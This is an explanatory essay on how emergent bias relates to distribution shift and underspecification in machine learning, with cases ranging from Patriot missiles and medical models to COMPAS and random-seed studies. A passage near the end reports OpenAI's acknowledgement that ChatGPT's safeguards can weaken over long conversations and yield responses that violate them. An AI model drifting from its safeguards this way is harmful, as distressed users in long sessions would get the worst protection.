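Nobody looked for this fault, though anyone could have found it by multiplying the hourly error by a hundred. On 11 February the army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Officials did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking, because they assumed that other users were not running it for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system, which took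 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The inputs x include the hours since the last restart and the target's speed, and both moved far outside the range the designers had planned for. The right answer, where a missile with a given speed will be a moment later, depends on physics and did not change. The case is therefore closest to a covariate shift, although the Patriot was a hand-written program with no training data. Researchers expect similar trouble from learned systems. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, lists a move from short to longer running times as an example of distribution shift.

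The fault endangered anyone who depended on a battery that had been running too long. If commanders had instead restarted the batteries guarding officers every morning and left the ones guarding enlisted men running for days, the same clock error would have put the enlisted men at a systematic disadvantage. Friedman and Nissenbaum could reasonably have called that arrangement biased. The two cases differ only in how the harm falls across groups, which the usual definition of distribution shift leaves out.

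Many distribution shifts harm no one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then does badly on paintings of them, which is not unfair to anyone. Emergent bias can come from changed values without a distribution shift, so neither emergent bias nor distribution shift is a kind of the other. They overlap where a change in the data leaves some group unfairly worse off.

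### Ancestry or resemblance?

The two ideas overlap a lot, but they seem to have developed separately. Friedman and Nissenbaum cite no work on drift, though such work existed by then. Widmer and Kubat, whose article came out in the same year, credit the term *concept drift* to earlier machine learning research, including a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger. They were interested in concepts that depend on a *hidden context*, which affects the right answer but is missing from the inputs. "Mild weather", for example, means different things in Siberia and Central Africa.

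The term "hidden context" describes well what the designers of the cash machine overlooked. But Widmer and Kubat wanted to reduce the number of mistakes, and did not ask who suffered from them. Their programs learn from a window of recent examples and forget older ones. One of them, FLORA2, discards a fifth of the window when its accuracy is low and falling. It can track its accuracy because it receives the correct answer after every prediction. But a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

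Statisticians had encountered the problem even earlier, in surveys. If some people are less likely than others to be sampled, conclusions drawn from the sample may be wrong for the population. Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with the first solution to this problem of *selection bias*, in 1974. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira writes in the 2009 volume that he thought of the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, and that such a shift was only a special form of a problem long known in statistics.

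The basic remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common its inputs are in use than in training. If seasonal workers made up 1 percent of the lender's records and make up 10 percent of its applicants now, each of their records counts ten times. Shimodaira showed that this helps when the model is too simple to express the true relationship, but that unweighted training is better when the model is correct.

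The preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* says that the conditions in which people develop a system will differ from those in which they use it, which could almost describe emergent bias. Its example is a spam filter that meets new types of spam. Storkey comes close to the concerns of Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article when he notes that a street survey may miss people with poor mobility, but he treats this as a source of error in the survey's estimates, not as a wrong done to the people it misses. The book's bibliography does not list the 1996 article.

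The article's influence is easier to find in writing on bias, where *Fuck the Algorithm* calls it ground-breaking. It could also have influenced research on distribution shift through conversation or other papers, even where it isn't cited. But the central ideas of distribution shift have a documented origin in survey statistics and research on drifting concepts, and they were in place before Barrainkua, Roh and their colleagues combined them with fairness. Those later researchers may owe something to the 1996 article, but the likeness between emergent bias and distribution shift is best explained as a similarity between ideas that arose separately.

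## What did the 1996 idea foresee about machine learning in use?

Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote about hand-written programs, but their article makes three claims that researchers can also check against learned systems:

- Bias belongs to a system in use and not to the system alone, so the same system can be fair in one place and biased in another.
- A system with no means of taking in new knowledge will come to misinform the people who rely on it.
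- A widely adopted system holds its users to its faults, because they can't negotiate with it or easily go elsewhere.

Many studies of learned systems show only that a system performs worse in a new setting, but evidence of emergent bias also has to show that the system unfairly disadvantaged some group.

### One rule in different settings

For the 2020–21 school year, school boards around Toronto sorted the children attending online into virtual classrooms by surname. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait for theirs. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, who describes this in *Fuck the Algorithm*, once supervised a university exam where alphabetical sorting put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall. All but one were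 Asian, but the sorting did them no harm because they had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar result in a more complicated system, online advertising. In an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, an ad for science and technology jobs was supposed to reach men and women equally but appeared 20 percent more often to men, even though women were, if anything, more likely to click on it. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to price, because women aged 25 to 34 are the audience advertisers value most and so the most expensive to reach. Selling attention at market prices seems harmless for shoe ads, but for job ads it means that fewer women hear about the jobs.

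In both cases a group loses out, and both support the claim that bias belongs to a system in use. That claim is partly true by definition, because a system that affects nobody can't treat anybody unfairly. It is harder to determine how often a change of setting changes who loses out when the system itself stays the same.

### Income models that cross state lines

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) studied this question in *Context matters for fairness* using American census records from 2019, split into 51 datasets, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. They trained a simple linear model on each dataset to predict from ten characteristics whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other 50. For comparison, they also trained a national model, each time leaving out the state they would test it on.

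They measured fairness by comparing error rates between white people and Black people, and between white people and everyone else. The two rates are the share of high earners the model classifies as low earners and the share of low earners it classifies as high earners. If a lender used the model, the misclassified high earners would be creditworthy people it turned away.

The state models usually had larger racial gaps than the national model when used in other states. Ghodsi and colleagues then tried to make the models fair by reweighting the training examples and penalising predictions that depended on race. The gaps shrank, but the corrected state models still did worse than the corrected national one, and the gaps for the mixed "other" group stayed larger than those for Black people. Even the corrected national model had unusually large gaps between white and Black people in some states,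 including Missouri, Montana and Indiana. Montana's cleaned data contained only 20 Black people.

The model trained on data from Puerto Rico shows how a small gap between racial groups can mislead. Only about 12 percent of the people in that data earned more than $50,000, and the model classified nearly all high earners elsewhere as low-income, whatever their race. The gap was therefore small, and a lender who checked only the gap would have thought this one of the fairest models.

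Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that a model does better where the population resembles the one it learned from, but the three states they single out don't fit this conclusion well. They measured resemblance by comparing the average characteristics of each pair of states, leaving out income. North Carolina was the most similar to the others, with a total distance of 1.81, and had an unfairness score of 0.35 (the sum of the gaps in the two error rates). Massachusetts was the least similar, at 17.72, and scored 0.30. Idaho, in the middle at 3.00, had the best score, 0.17.

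The study shows gaps between groups when models trained on one state's data are used in other states, but it can't show how much the change of state contributed. It compares these models with a national model, but doesn't compare each model's gap in its home state with its gap elsewhere. The national dataset has almost 1.7 million records and Wyoming's has 3,154, so the national model may be fairer partly because it had more data to learn from. Nobody used these predictions to make decisions, so the gaps only suggest what could happen to real applicants.

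### Skin conditions and intensive care

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states. The model chose among 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and an answer counted as correct if the right condition was among its top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the American service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Schrouff (2022), in *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift*, explains that in new settings the model stayed accurate for younger patients but became less accurate as patients' age increased.

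A review before release could therefore have found this model fair to every age group, and that finding would have been correct for the American patients. In Colombia, older patients would have received worse diagnoses for reasons unrelated to their conduct or choices. This is close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum described, although Schrouff and colleagues tested the model on past cases, so no patient depended on its answers.

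They also set out when fairness should survive a move. In the notation for distribution shift, where x is the inputs, a the group and y the right answer, the gap between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction stays the same if

p_train(x | a) = p_use(x | a)

This means that the people in each group look the same to the model in both places, so it treats them the same way. If the concern is error rates among people with the same right answer, the condition is

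p_train(x | y, a) = p_use(x | y, a)

In the skin example, the model's inputs for older patients with eczema would have to resemble those in its training data. To test such conditions, Schrouff and colleagues weighted the cases so that the two countries matched in age and sex, and found that the remaining features still differed. None of the conditions for keeping fairness held. Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of skin conditions, and had different numbers of photographs per case. For women over 65 with one common kind of growth, the median was three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian.

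A second experiment used data from a single Boston hospital system. The model predicted from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care whether the stay would last more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues developed it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, so comparing only its size would have missed a change in which patients were worse off. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

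Schrouff also reports an attempt to make the model's predictions fairer. The correction worked in the general units but made predictions slightly less fair in the cardiac units. *RISED* (2026), a proposal for testing medical AI before release, cites 2024 research finding that, more generally, such corrections often fail to carry over to new data.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

These experiments moved models between datasets, whereas Google Health took a working system into clinics in Thailand to look for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The system gave one in under ten minutes, and in laboratory tests it had been more than 90 percent accurate, matching specialists.

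For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics. They found that local conditions affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* summarises the main problem. Developers had trained the system on high-quality scans, and it rejected any image below a set standard. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

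Like the cash machine that relied on written instructions, the system worked as its engineers intended but needed something its new setting often lacked. The overall rejection rate doesn't show which patients were affected. If poorly lit clinics mostly serve poor or rural patients, the system put those patients at a systematic disadvantage. If rejection rates were about the same across clinics and types of patient, the service was worse but not biased. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require rejection rates by clinic and by type of patient.

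The trouble also seems to have been fixable. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later followed patients through screening in Thailand's national programme. The system correctly cleared 95.4 percent of patients without the target condition, compared with 95.5 percent for retina specialists. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues still advised anyone introducing such a system to consider local circumstances and ways of working.

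### Group differences across hospitals

More recent research suggests that hospitals often measure the wrong thing when they test a model developed elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) sorts each new hospital's patients by whether they resemble those in the development data. In every case, performance was markedly worse for the patients who didn't, and in three of the hospitals they made up a substantial share of all patients. The usual test hides this difference by averaging over everyone. These patients are not a social group, though, so this too is evidence of worse performance and not yet of bias.

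A fairness audit has to compare groups that people have reason to care about. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searches a model's results for groups on which it performs badly. Among men with a high body mass index, the model was 89 percent accurate but detected only about 10 percent of cases. Its accuracy was high because most of these men did not have the condition. Among patients with medical devices who needed an interpreter, it was also 89 percent accurate and detected 37 percent of cases. Some of the other groups are less informative, such as patients for whom the model predicted "negative", because a model will naturally miss most of the cases in a group defined that way.

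*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) scores how exposed groups of patients are to *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally good models disagree about the same patients. A patient's result may then depend on which model the developers happened to pick. Across 145 hospitals in an American intensive-care database, the scores ran from 0.032 to 0.394, a twelvefold range. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a hospital needed only 50 test cases to qualify. Disagreement between models is a reason to audit each hospital separately, but it doesn't prove that any model is unfair.

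The same paper also compared the distance between distributions with the change in a model's performance for each of 156 subgroups, and found only a weak correlation (−0.138). The check was exploratory, but like the North Carolina result, it suggests that a hospital can't infer fair treatment from how typical its patients look.

Researchers often don't compare how well a system works for different groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of systems that classify ultrasound images of fetuses. Twenty-seven tested a system at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 compared groups of mothers, and five of these found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. At least in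 this field, there is therefore broader evidence that systems get worse in new places than that they get worse unfairly, partly because fewer studies have checked for unfairness.

### Knowledge that never arrives

The 1996 claim about new knowledge seems easy to apply to learned systems, whose weights usually don't change after training. Friedman and Nissenbaum's AIDS program became outdated because doctors learned something that nobody could add to it. With a learned system, the people running it may also never learn the relevant fact themselves.

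*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* retells a case from Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm, a college student, had taken time off for treatment of bipolar disorder. Employers repeatedly rejected him before the interview stage, and he found that his answers on a personality test were the reason. O'Neil contrasts these employers with the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team, which will notice if a player it passed over becomes a star elsewhere and can then improve its model. The companies that rejected Behm will probably never hear of it if he becomes an excellent employee somewhere else.

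A company could retrain its system every year and still not correct the mistake, because its records cover only the people it hired and so never include the knowledge it needs. Behm's experience suggests that such tests are unfair to people with mental illness, and they may break American disability law. But this is one applicant's story, and measuring the unfairness would take rejection rates for many applicants with and without such illnesses.

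### Users held to a system's faults

Behm could not solve his problem by applying elsewhere, because many employers used similar tests. Friedman and Nissenbaum had worried about this effect of wide adoption. The best-known example in the courts is COMPAS, Northpointe's software for estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe created it to help probation officers choose treatments, but judges came to use it in sentencing.

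The news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,000 defendants in one Florida county with their criminal charges over the next two years. COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But among those it rated higher risk, about 60 percent of each race faced new charges.

Both findings can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first and 400 in the second will reoffend. The software flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group will reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 40 percent, but only 120 of the 600 in the second, or 20 percent. A high score is equally reliable for both groups, but a defendant who won't reoffend is twice as likely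 to get one if he belongs to the first.

ProPublica's results show a difference between racial groups, but they don't show that the move from probation to sentencing caused it. The scores might have had the same racial pattern in probation work. The move did make mistakes more serious, since a probation officer who trusts a wrong score may send someone to a treatment he doesn't need, while a judge who trusts it may keep him in prison longer. The racial difference is therefore probably preexisting bias that the new use made more harmful.

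COMPAS does support the claim that people can't easily contest a system's faults. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high score when sentencing him, and Loomis argued on appeal that this violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court rejected the argument in 2016, partly because he could check his own answers to the questionnaire. But Northpointe treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so Loomis had no way to check how much each one counted.

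Wide adoption doesn't always have this effect. When COVID-19 closed exam halls in 2020, the British authorities used an algorithm to assign school-leavers' grades. It tended to lower the grades teachers had given at state schools and was more likely to raise those of private-school students. Students protested for days, chanting the slogan that Stinson took for her title, and the government withdrew the grades. Thousands of students had received bad news on the same morning and could compare results, but job applicants rarely can. An American civil-liberties lawyer made this point about employers who show job ads only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Whether users remain stuck with a fault seems to depend on their being able to see that they share it, as well as on how widely people have adopted the system.

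### A chatbot in long conversations

Chatbot developers can't list in advance what people will ask. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 statement about how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, OpenAI wrote that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support as well as for search, coding and writing. It also acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide, but give an answer that violated the safeguards after many more messages.

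Like the Patriot battery at Dhahran, the system became less reliable the longer a session lasted, and people ran it for longer than its safeguards could handle. This is clearly a mismatch between use and design. It doesn't show unfairness to a group, because OpenAI did not compare different kinds of users. Unfairness could plausibly arise if lonely or distressed people have the longest conversations, because the safeguards would then be weakest for the people who need them most. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare how often the safeguards fail for different kinds of users and how long those users' conversations tend to be.

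### New names for the old category

Later researchers split emergent bias into several categories, often without requiring that anyone be treated unfairly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), David Danks and Alex London use the term *transfer context bias* for problems that arise when people use an algorithm outside its intended setting. Their example is a self-driving car built for American roads and used in a country that drives on the left. The car would endanger everyone nearby, but Danks and London still count this as bias because they define bias as departure from a standard, which need not be a moral one.

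Harini Suresh and John Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish changes in a model's purpose from changes in the population it serves. They use *deployment bias* for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it, and give risk scores in sentencing as an example. A model has *representation bias* if its training sample doesn't reflect the people it will serve, as would be the case for the skin model in Colombia. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have classed both mismatches as emergent bias.

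*The Gold in Bias* divides bias even more finely, into 30 types in four families. Its use-case bias covers only changes of purpose, which are one part of the 1996 category. The paper treats out-of-date knowledge as a problem of biased data, and discusses speakers of less common languages under measurement bias. Its example is a language model's *tokenizer*, which breaks text into pieces before the model processes it. A tokenizer designed mainly for English might split "I like reading books" into four pieces and the same sentence in Swahili into seven. A service that charges by the piece would charge Swahili speakers 75 percent more. These users are in much the same position as the bank customers who can't read the cash machine's instructions, but their problem is now called measurement bias.

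The finer categories help a developer decide what to fix. A developer who finds representation bias can collect different data, but one who finds deployment bias has to change how people use the model. However, a developer could use such a list to find every kind of mismatch without asking whether anyone was wronged, which was the question that motivated the 1996 article.

### Does the old category fit?

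The legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that emergent bias "almost perfectly captures" the risks of machine learning, because different kinds of bias can merge in learned systems and produce changing results that disadvantage particular groups. Stinson criticizes the 1996 scheme as "not fine-grained enough" in a manuscript dated January 2022 and made public in 2025.

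Stinson's test case is Street Bump, a phone app that detects when a car goes over a bump and reports the location to the officials who allocate road repairs. The app was supposed to make repairs fairer, but it favoured roads in wealthy neighbourhoods, where smartphones were more common. This could count as either preexisting or emergent bias, and Stinson adds that it could also be technical bias, because the app needs a certain kind of phone.

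She proposes asking separately where in the making and use of a system the bias occurs and whether anyone is to blame for it. Bias can occur in the choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building or use. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and one who doesn't see a risk but should have is negligent. Street Bump's designers may have been neither reckless nor negligent, but the app would still be biased.

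Katyal and Stinson disagree less than their verdicts suggest. If biases merge in learned systems, as Katyal believes, then a scheme that sorts them by source will have trouble with many cases, as Stinson argues. COMPAS is one such case, since the source of its racial gap probably predates its use in sentencing. Katyal's "almost perfectly" is also too generous, because many of the problems in new settings, such as the rejected images in Thailand, have not been shown to affect any group unfairly.

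Stinson's alternative also has a weakness, as the skin model shows. The model's training data were adequate for American patients, and using it in Colombia is hardly misuse. A reviewer who inspected the data and the use separately might find nothing wrong with either, because the disadvantage to older patients arises only from the combination. The term "emergent bias" describes that combination. It is a poor label for sorting cases like Street Bump, but it gives reviewers a reason to compare the people whose data were used to build a system with the people it will serve.

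## Why can tests before release miss how a learned system will behave?

Developers usually test a learned system on examples that they set aside at random before training. A good score on this *held-out test* is evidence of how the system will perform on more examples of the same kind, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on other kinds, as the skin model's results in Colombia suggest. Even developers who know that the setting will change may not be able to predict how their system will behave in the new one, because the training data may not determine that behavior.

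### Several models that fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently elsewhere, and the procedure has no way to select the one that behaves well.

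Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two parameters. The transmission rate β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

Suppose the number grows by 10 percent a day. That fits β = 0.2 and D = 10, because 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It fits β = 0.6 and D = 2 just as well, because 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

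1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

In a city of a million people, the first pair of values gives a peak of about 153,000 infected and the second about 15,000. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to show which pair is right, but a doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could tell immediately.

A neural network has far more parameters, but the problem is the same. Shah and colleagues explain that a system can learn the wrong goal because two settings of its parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one the developers get depends partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a model's design and training method to favour some solutions over others. It also depends on random choices, such as the starting weights. A number called the *random seed* determines these choices.

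In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show both influences in a toy task. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every string the networks should accept had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested. Every string they should reject had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 scored at least 99 percent on held-out strings.

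Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested. One cluster of networks accepted almost all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. A few networks used a third rule based only on the first symbol. They can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

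Networks with two or three layers could learn either main rule, depending on the seed and other training settings. One-layer networks never learned to check nesting, and they all learned to count when Li and colleagues added a common penalty on large weights. A developer who retrained such a network with a dozen seeds would see the same behaviour every time, and might wrongly conclude that the data required it. Retraining can reveal underspecification if the runs disagree, but it can't rule it out.

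Other failures come from patterns in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so using them made a model more accurate there. In the parentheses task, by contrast, a network could have learned the better rule without losing any accuracy.

### Tracing a rule and testing a model

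A reviewer could tell how a hand-written program for the same task works by reading its code, without any test strings. If the program only compares the totals of opening and closing parentheses at the end, it is counting them and will accept ")(". If it stops as soon as the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones, it is checking nesting and will reject that string.

Reading a written program's rule can also help people choose which cases to test. They may still not think to look for a fault, as happened with the leading-member procedure.

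Developers can test a learned system on a new input before release, but they have to think of the input first, and the system's weights give them little help with that. They also cannot work out the system's behaviour from its training data and training code, because these may be compatible with several behaviours.

Li and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. A transformer contains *attention heads*, components that control how much each part of the input influences the result. In some networks, the heads' activity on ordinary strings tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Inspecting a network can therefore help predict its behaviour, but Li and colleagues already knew which two rules to look for. Disabling the heads also showed that some had worked against the nesting rule, so the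 pattern helped predict whether a network would apply the rule but did not show how it did so.

### Digit readers and ZIP codes

In *Unfit for intended use*, a talk at Linköping University, Kiri Wagstaff (2025) applies the term "emergent bias" to learned systems. She took systems trained on 60,000 images of single handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and used them to read five-digit American ZIP codes. For the test, she sampled 10,000 valid ZIP codes and assembled each from images of digits written by one person. A system got a ZIP code right only if it read all five digits correctly.

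If errors were independent and every digit equally hard, a system that reads single digits with accuracy p would read ZIP codes with accuracy p⁵. The table compares p⁵ with Wagstaff's results. The last three systems are neural networks, while the random forest and the support vector machine are older methods.

| System | Single digits | p⁵ | ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.77% | 84.9% | 89.71% |
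| Support vector machine | 97.93% | 90.1% | 93.00% |
| 3-layer network | 98.75% | 93.9% | 95.64% |
| 5-layer network | 98.73% | 93.8% | 95.85% |
| VGG-like network | 98.79% | 94.1% | 97.01% |

The three networks differ by at most 6 digits in 10,000, too small a difference to choose among them. Yet the VGG-like network misread 299 ZIP codes, while the 3-layer network misread 436.

This contrast may be partly an accident of the September figures. Wagstaff's paper on the same study, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (December 2025), reports the same ZIP code results but gives error rates on single digits of 1.40 percent for the two smaller networks and 0.83 percent for the VGG-like one. By those figures, the network that did best on single digits also did best on ZIP codes. The two smaller networks, which tied on single digits, differed by only 21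 ZIP codes in 10,000, which could easily be chance.

Every system did better on ZIP codes than the fifth power predicts. One possible reason is that errors cluster by writer. Suppose the 3-layer network read 95 percent of writers perfectly and misread a quarter of the digits of the other 5 percent. Its accuracy on single digits would still be 98.75 percent, but its accuracy on ZIP codes would be

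0.95 × 1⁵ + 0.05 × 0.75⁵ = 96.2 percent

instead of 93.9. The errors are just as numerous, but several of them fall in the same ZIP code and spoil it only once.

Wagstaff instead points to the mix of digits. Eights and nines are rarer in ZIP codes than in the MNIST test, and systems don't read every digit equally well. The choice of writers probably also helped. High-school students wrote half of the MNIST test digits, and earlier systems had read students' writing less accurately than that of Census Bureau employees. At most 500 of the roughly 1,800 writers in Wagstaff's test pool were students, so students wrote a smaller share of her ZIP codes. To isolate the effect of clustering, one could rebuild the same ZIP codes with each digit from a different writer in the same pool.

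Wagstaff's regional results are more relevant to bias. She grouped the ZIP codes into sectors by their first two digits. The support vector machine's error rate ranged from 1 percent in a Massachusetts sector to 13 percent in Puerto Rico's. The VGG-like network's error rate ranged from zero in Vermont to 8 percent in a Los Angeles sector. Nationally, the network made less than half as many errors as the support vector machine, but its error rate was 5 percentage points higher in the sector that includes Wyoming.

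Differences like these can arise because all the ZIP codes in a sector start with the same digits, so a small weakness on one digit can lower accuracy across a whole region. Suppose a system reads eights with 96 percent accuracy and every other digit with 99 percent. It would correctly read about 95 percent of ZIP codes without an eight, but only 89 percent of those with two.

Each sector had only about 100 test ZIP codes on average, so a gap of 5 percentage points is about five ZIP codes, and some of the gaps on Wagstaff's map are probably due to chance. If a gap is real, though, it fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias, because the system would keep misreading the same ZIP codes, and living in Puerto Rico is not a reasonable ground for getting mail late.

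No test on single digits could have revealed the geographical bias. Wagstaff points out that such bias is "not even defined" for them, since a single digit has no region. In the notation for distribution shift, the data have no variable a for region until somebody combines five digits into an address. Wagstaff also quotes the 1996 claim that emergent bias arises only in a context of use, but she found it without involving a post office, by imagining the use and building a test for it.

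### Models that differ only in their seed

Wagstaff compared different kinds of system, so their designs may explain why they failed in different regions. An earlier study by D'Amour and colleagues, in 2020, controlled for design by training the same design on the same data several times, changing little except the random seed. They checked that the models did about equally well on the standard test, then gave them *stress tests*, which examine how a model handles a particular kind of input.

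In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for images with altered brightness and 0.2 points for photographs of objects in unusual settings. How much the seed affects accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the images differ from those in the standard test.

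Another experiment used ten models that detect diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the Thai screening study. The models differed only in the random start of *fine-tuning*, the last stage of training, which prepares a model for a specific task. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the fifth.

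The evidence on skin type is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy across four skin types. Only one type showed more variation between models than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, one such result is not very surprising even if the seed has no special effect on any skin type.

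The effect was much clearer for gender stereotypes. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Across the 100 models, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main task, and these scores were only weakly related to how much they relied on gender, so a developer who chose a model by its score would have been choosing its degree of stereotyping almost at random.

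### Language models since 2025

Recent research on language models has had mixed results. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The transformers differed only in random seed, and their final training losses (a measure of error) were within 5 percent of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each transformer to calculate angles between lines joining cities, with examples each using cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

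On new questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89 percent of the time. On questions that combined the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Training loss was a poor predictor of accuracy on the combined questions. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on them.

Repeating only the fine-tuning with new seeds usually changed the results much less than repeating the earlier training. Many developers build on a model that someone else trained, so they can repeat only the fine-tuning. They could get consistent results and never learn that another run of the original training would have produced a different system.

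Yang and Park also tried to transfer the ability from a good model to poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs on ordinary text did not change their accuracy on the combined questions, but training them to imitate its internal representation of the cities raised it to about 28 percent. Models can thus give very similar answers in a familiar setting and still differ in what they can do outside it.

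On more ordinary language tasks, the seed often matters little. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares models trained with three seeds under 96 training configurations and tests them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the models tended to handle the few phenomena with larger gaps poorly.

Larger models may also vary less between training runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained with different random seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. Models agreed less about rare words than common ones. People whose vocabulary is rare in the training data might therefore get less predictable results, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this.

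Two models can have the same average score and still disagree about individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two models that are both 60 percent accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20 percent of the items. Models that behave alike can also work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), small models with different seeds learned to interpret ambiguous words about equally well, but the attention heads most involved were in different layers. Someone who has worked out how one model does this can't assume that a retrained copy does it in the same place.

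It is hard to know how far these findings apply to the largest models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs so that researchers could compare ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot, and training a full-sized model ten times would be very expensive.

### What better tests need to know

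Wagstaff and D'Amour and colleagues found these differences by testing finished models before anyone relied on them. Tests by subgroup and in the setting of use would have caught the regional errors, the trouble with the fifth camera and the gender stereotypes. Ordinary held-out tests also work well for their intended purpose. In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered 50,000 test digits that nobody had used in 25 years of MNIST research. Error rates on the recovered digits differed slightly, but the ranking of systems remained broadly reliable. They concluded that a change in the data is a far greater danger than using the same test too often.

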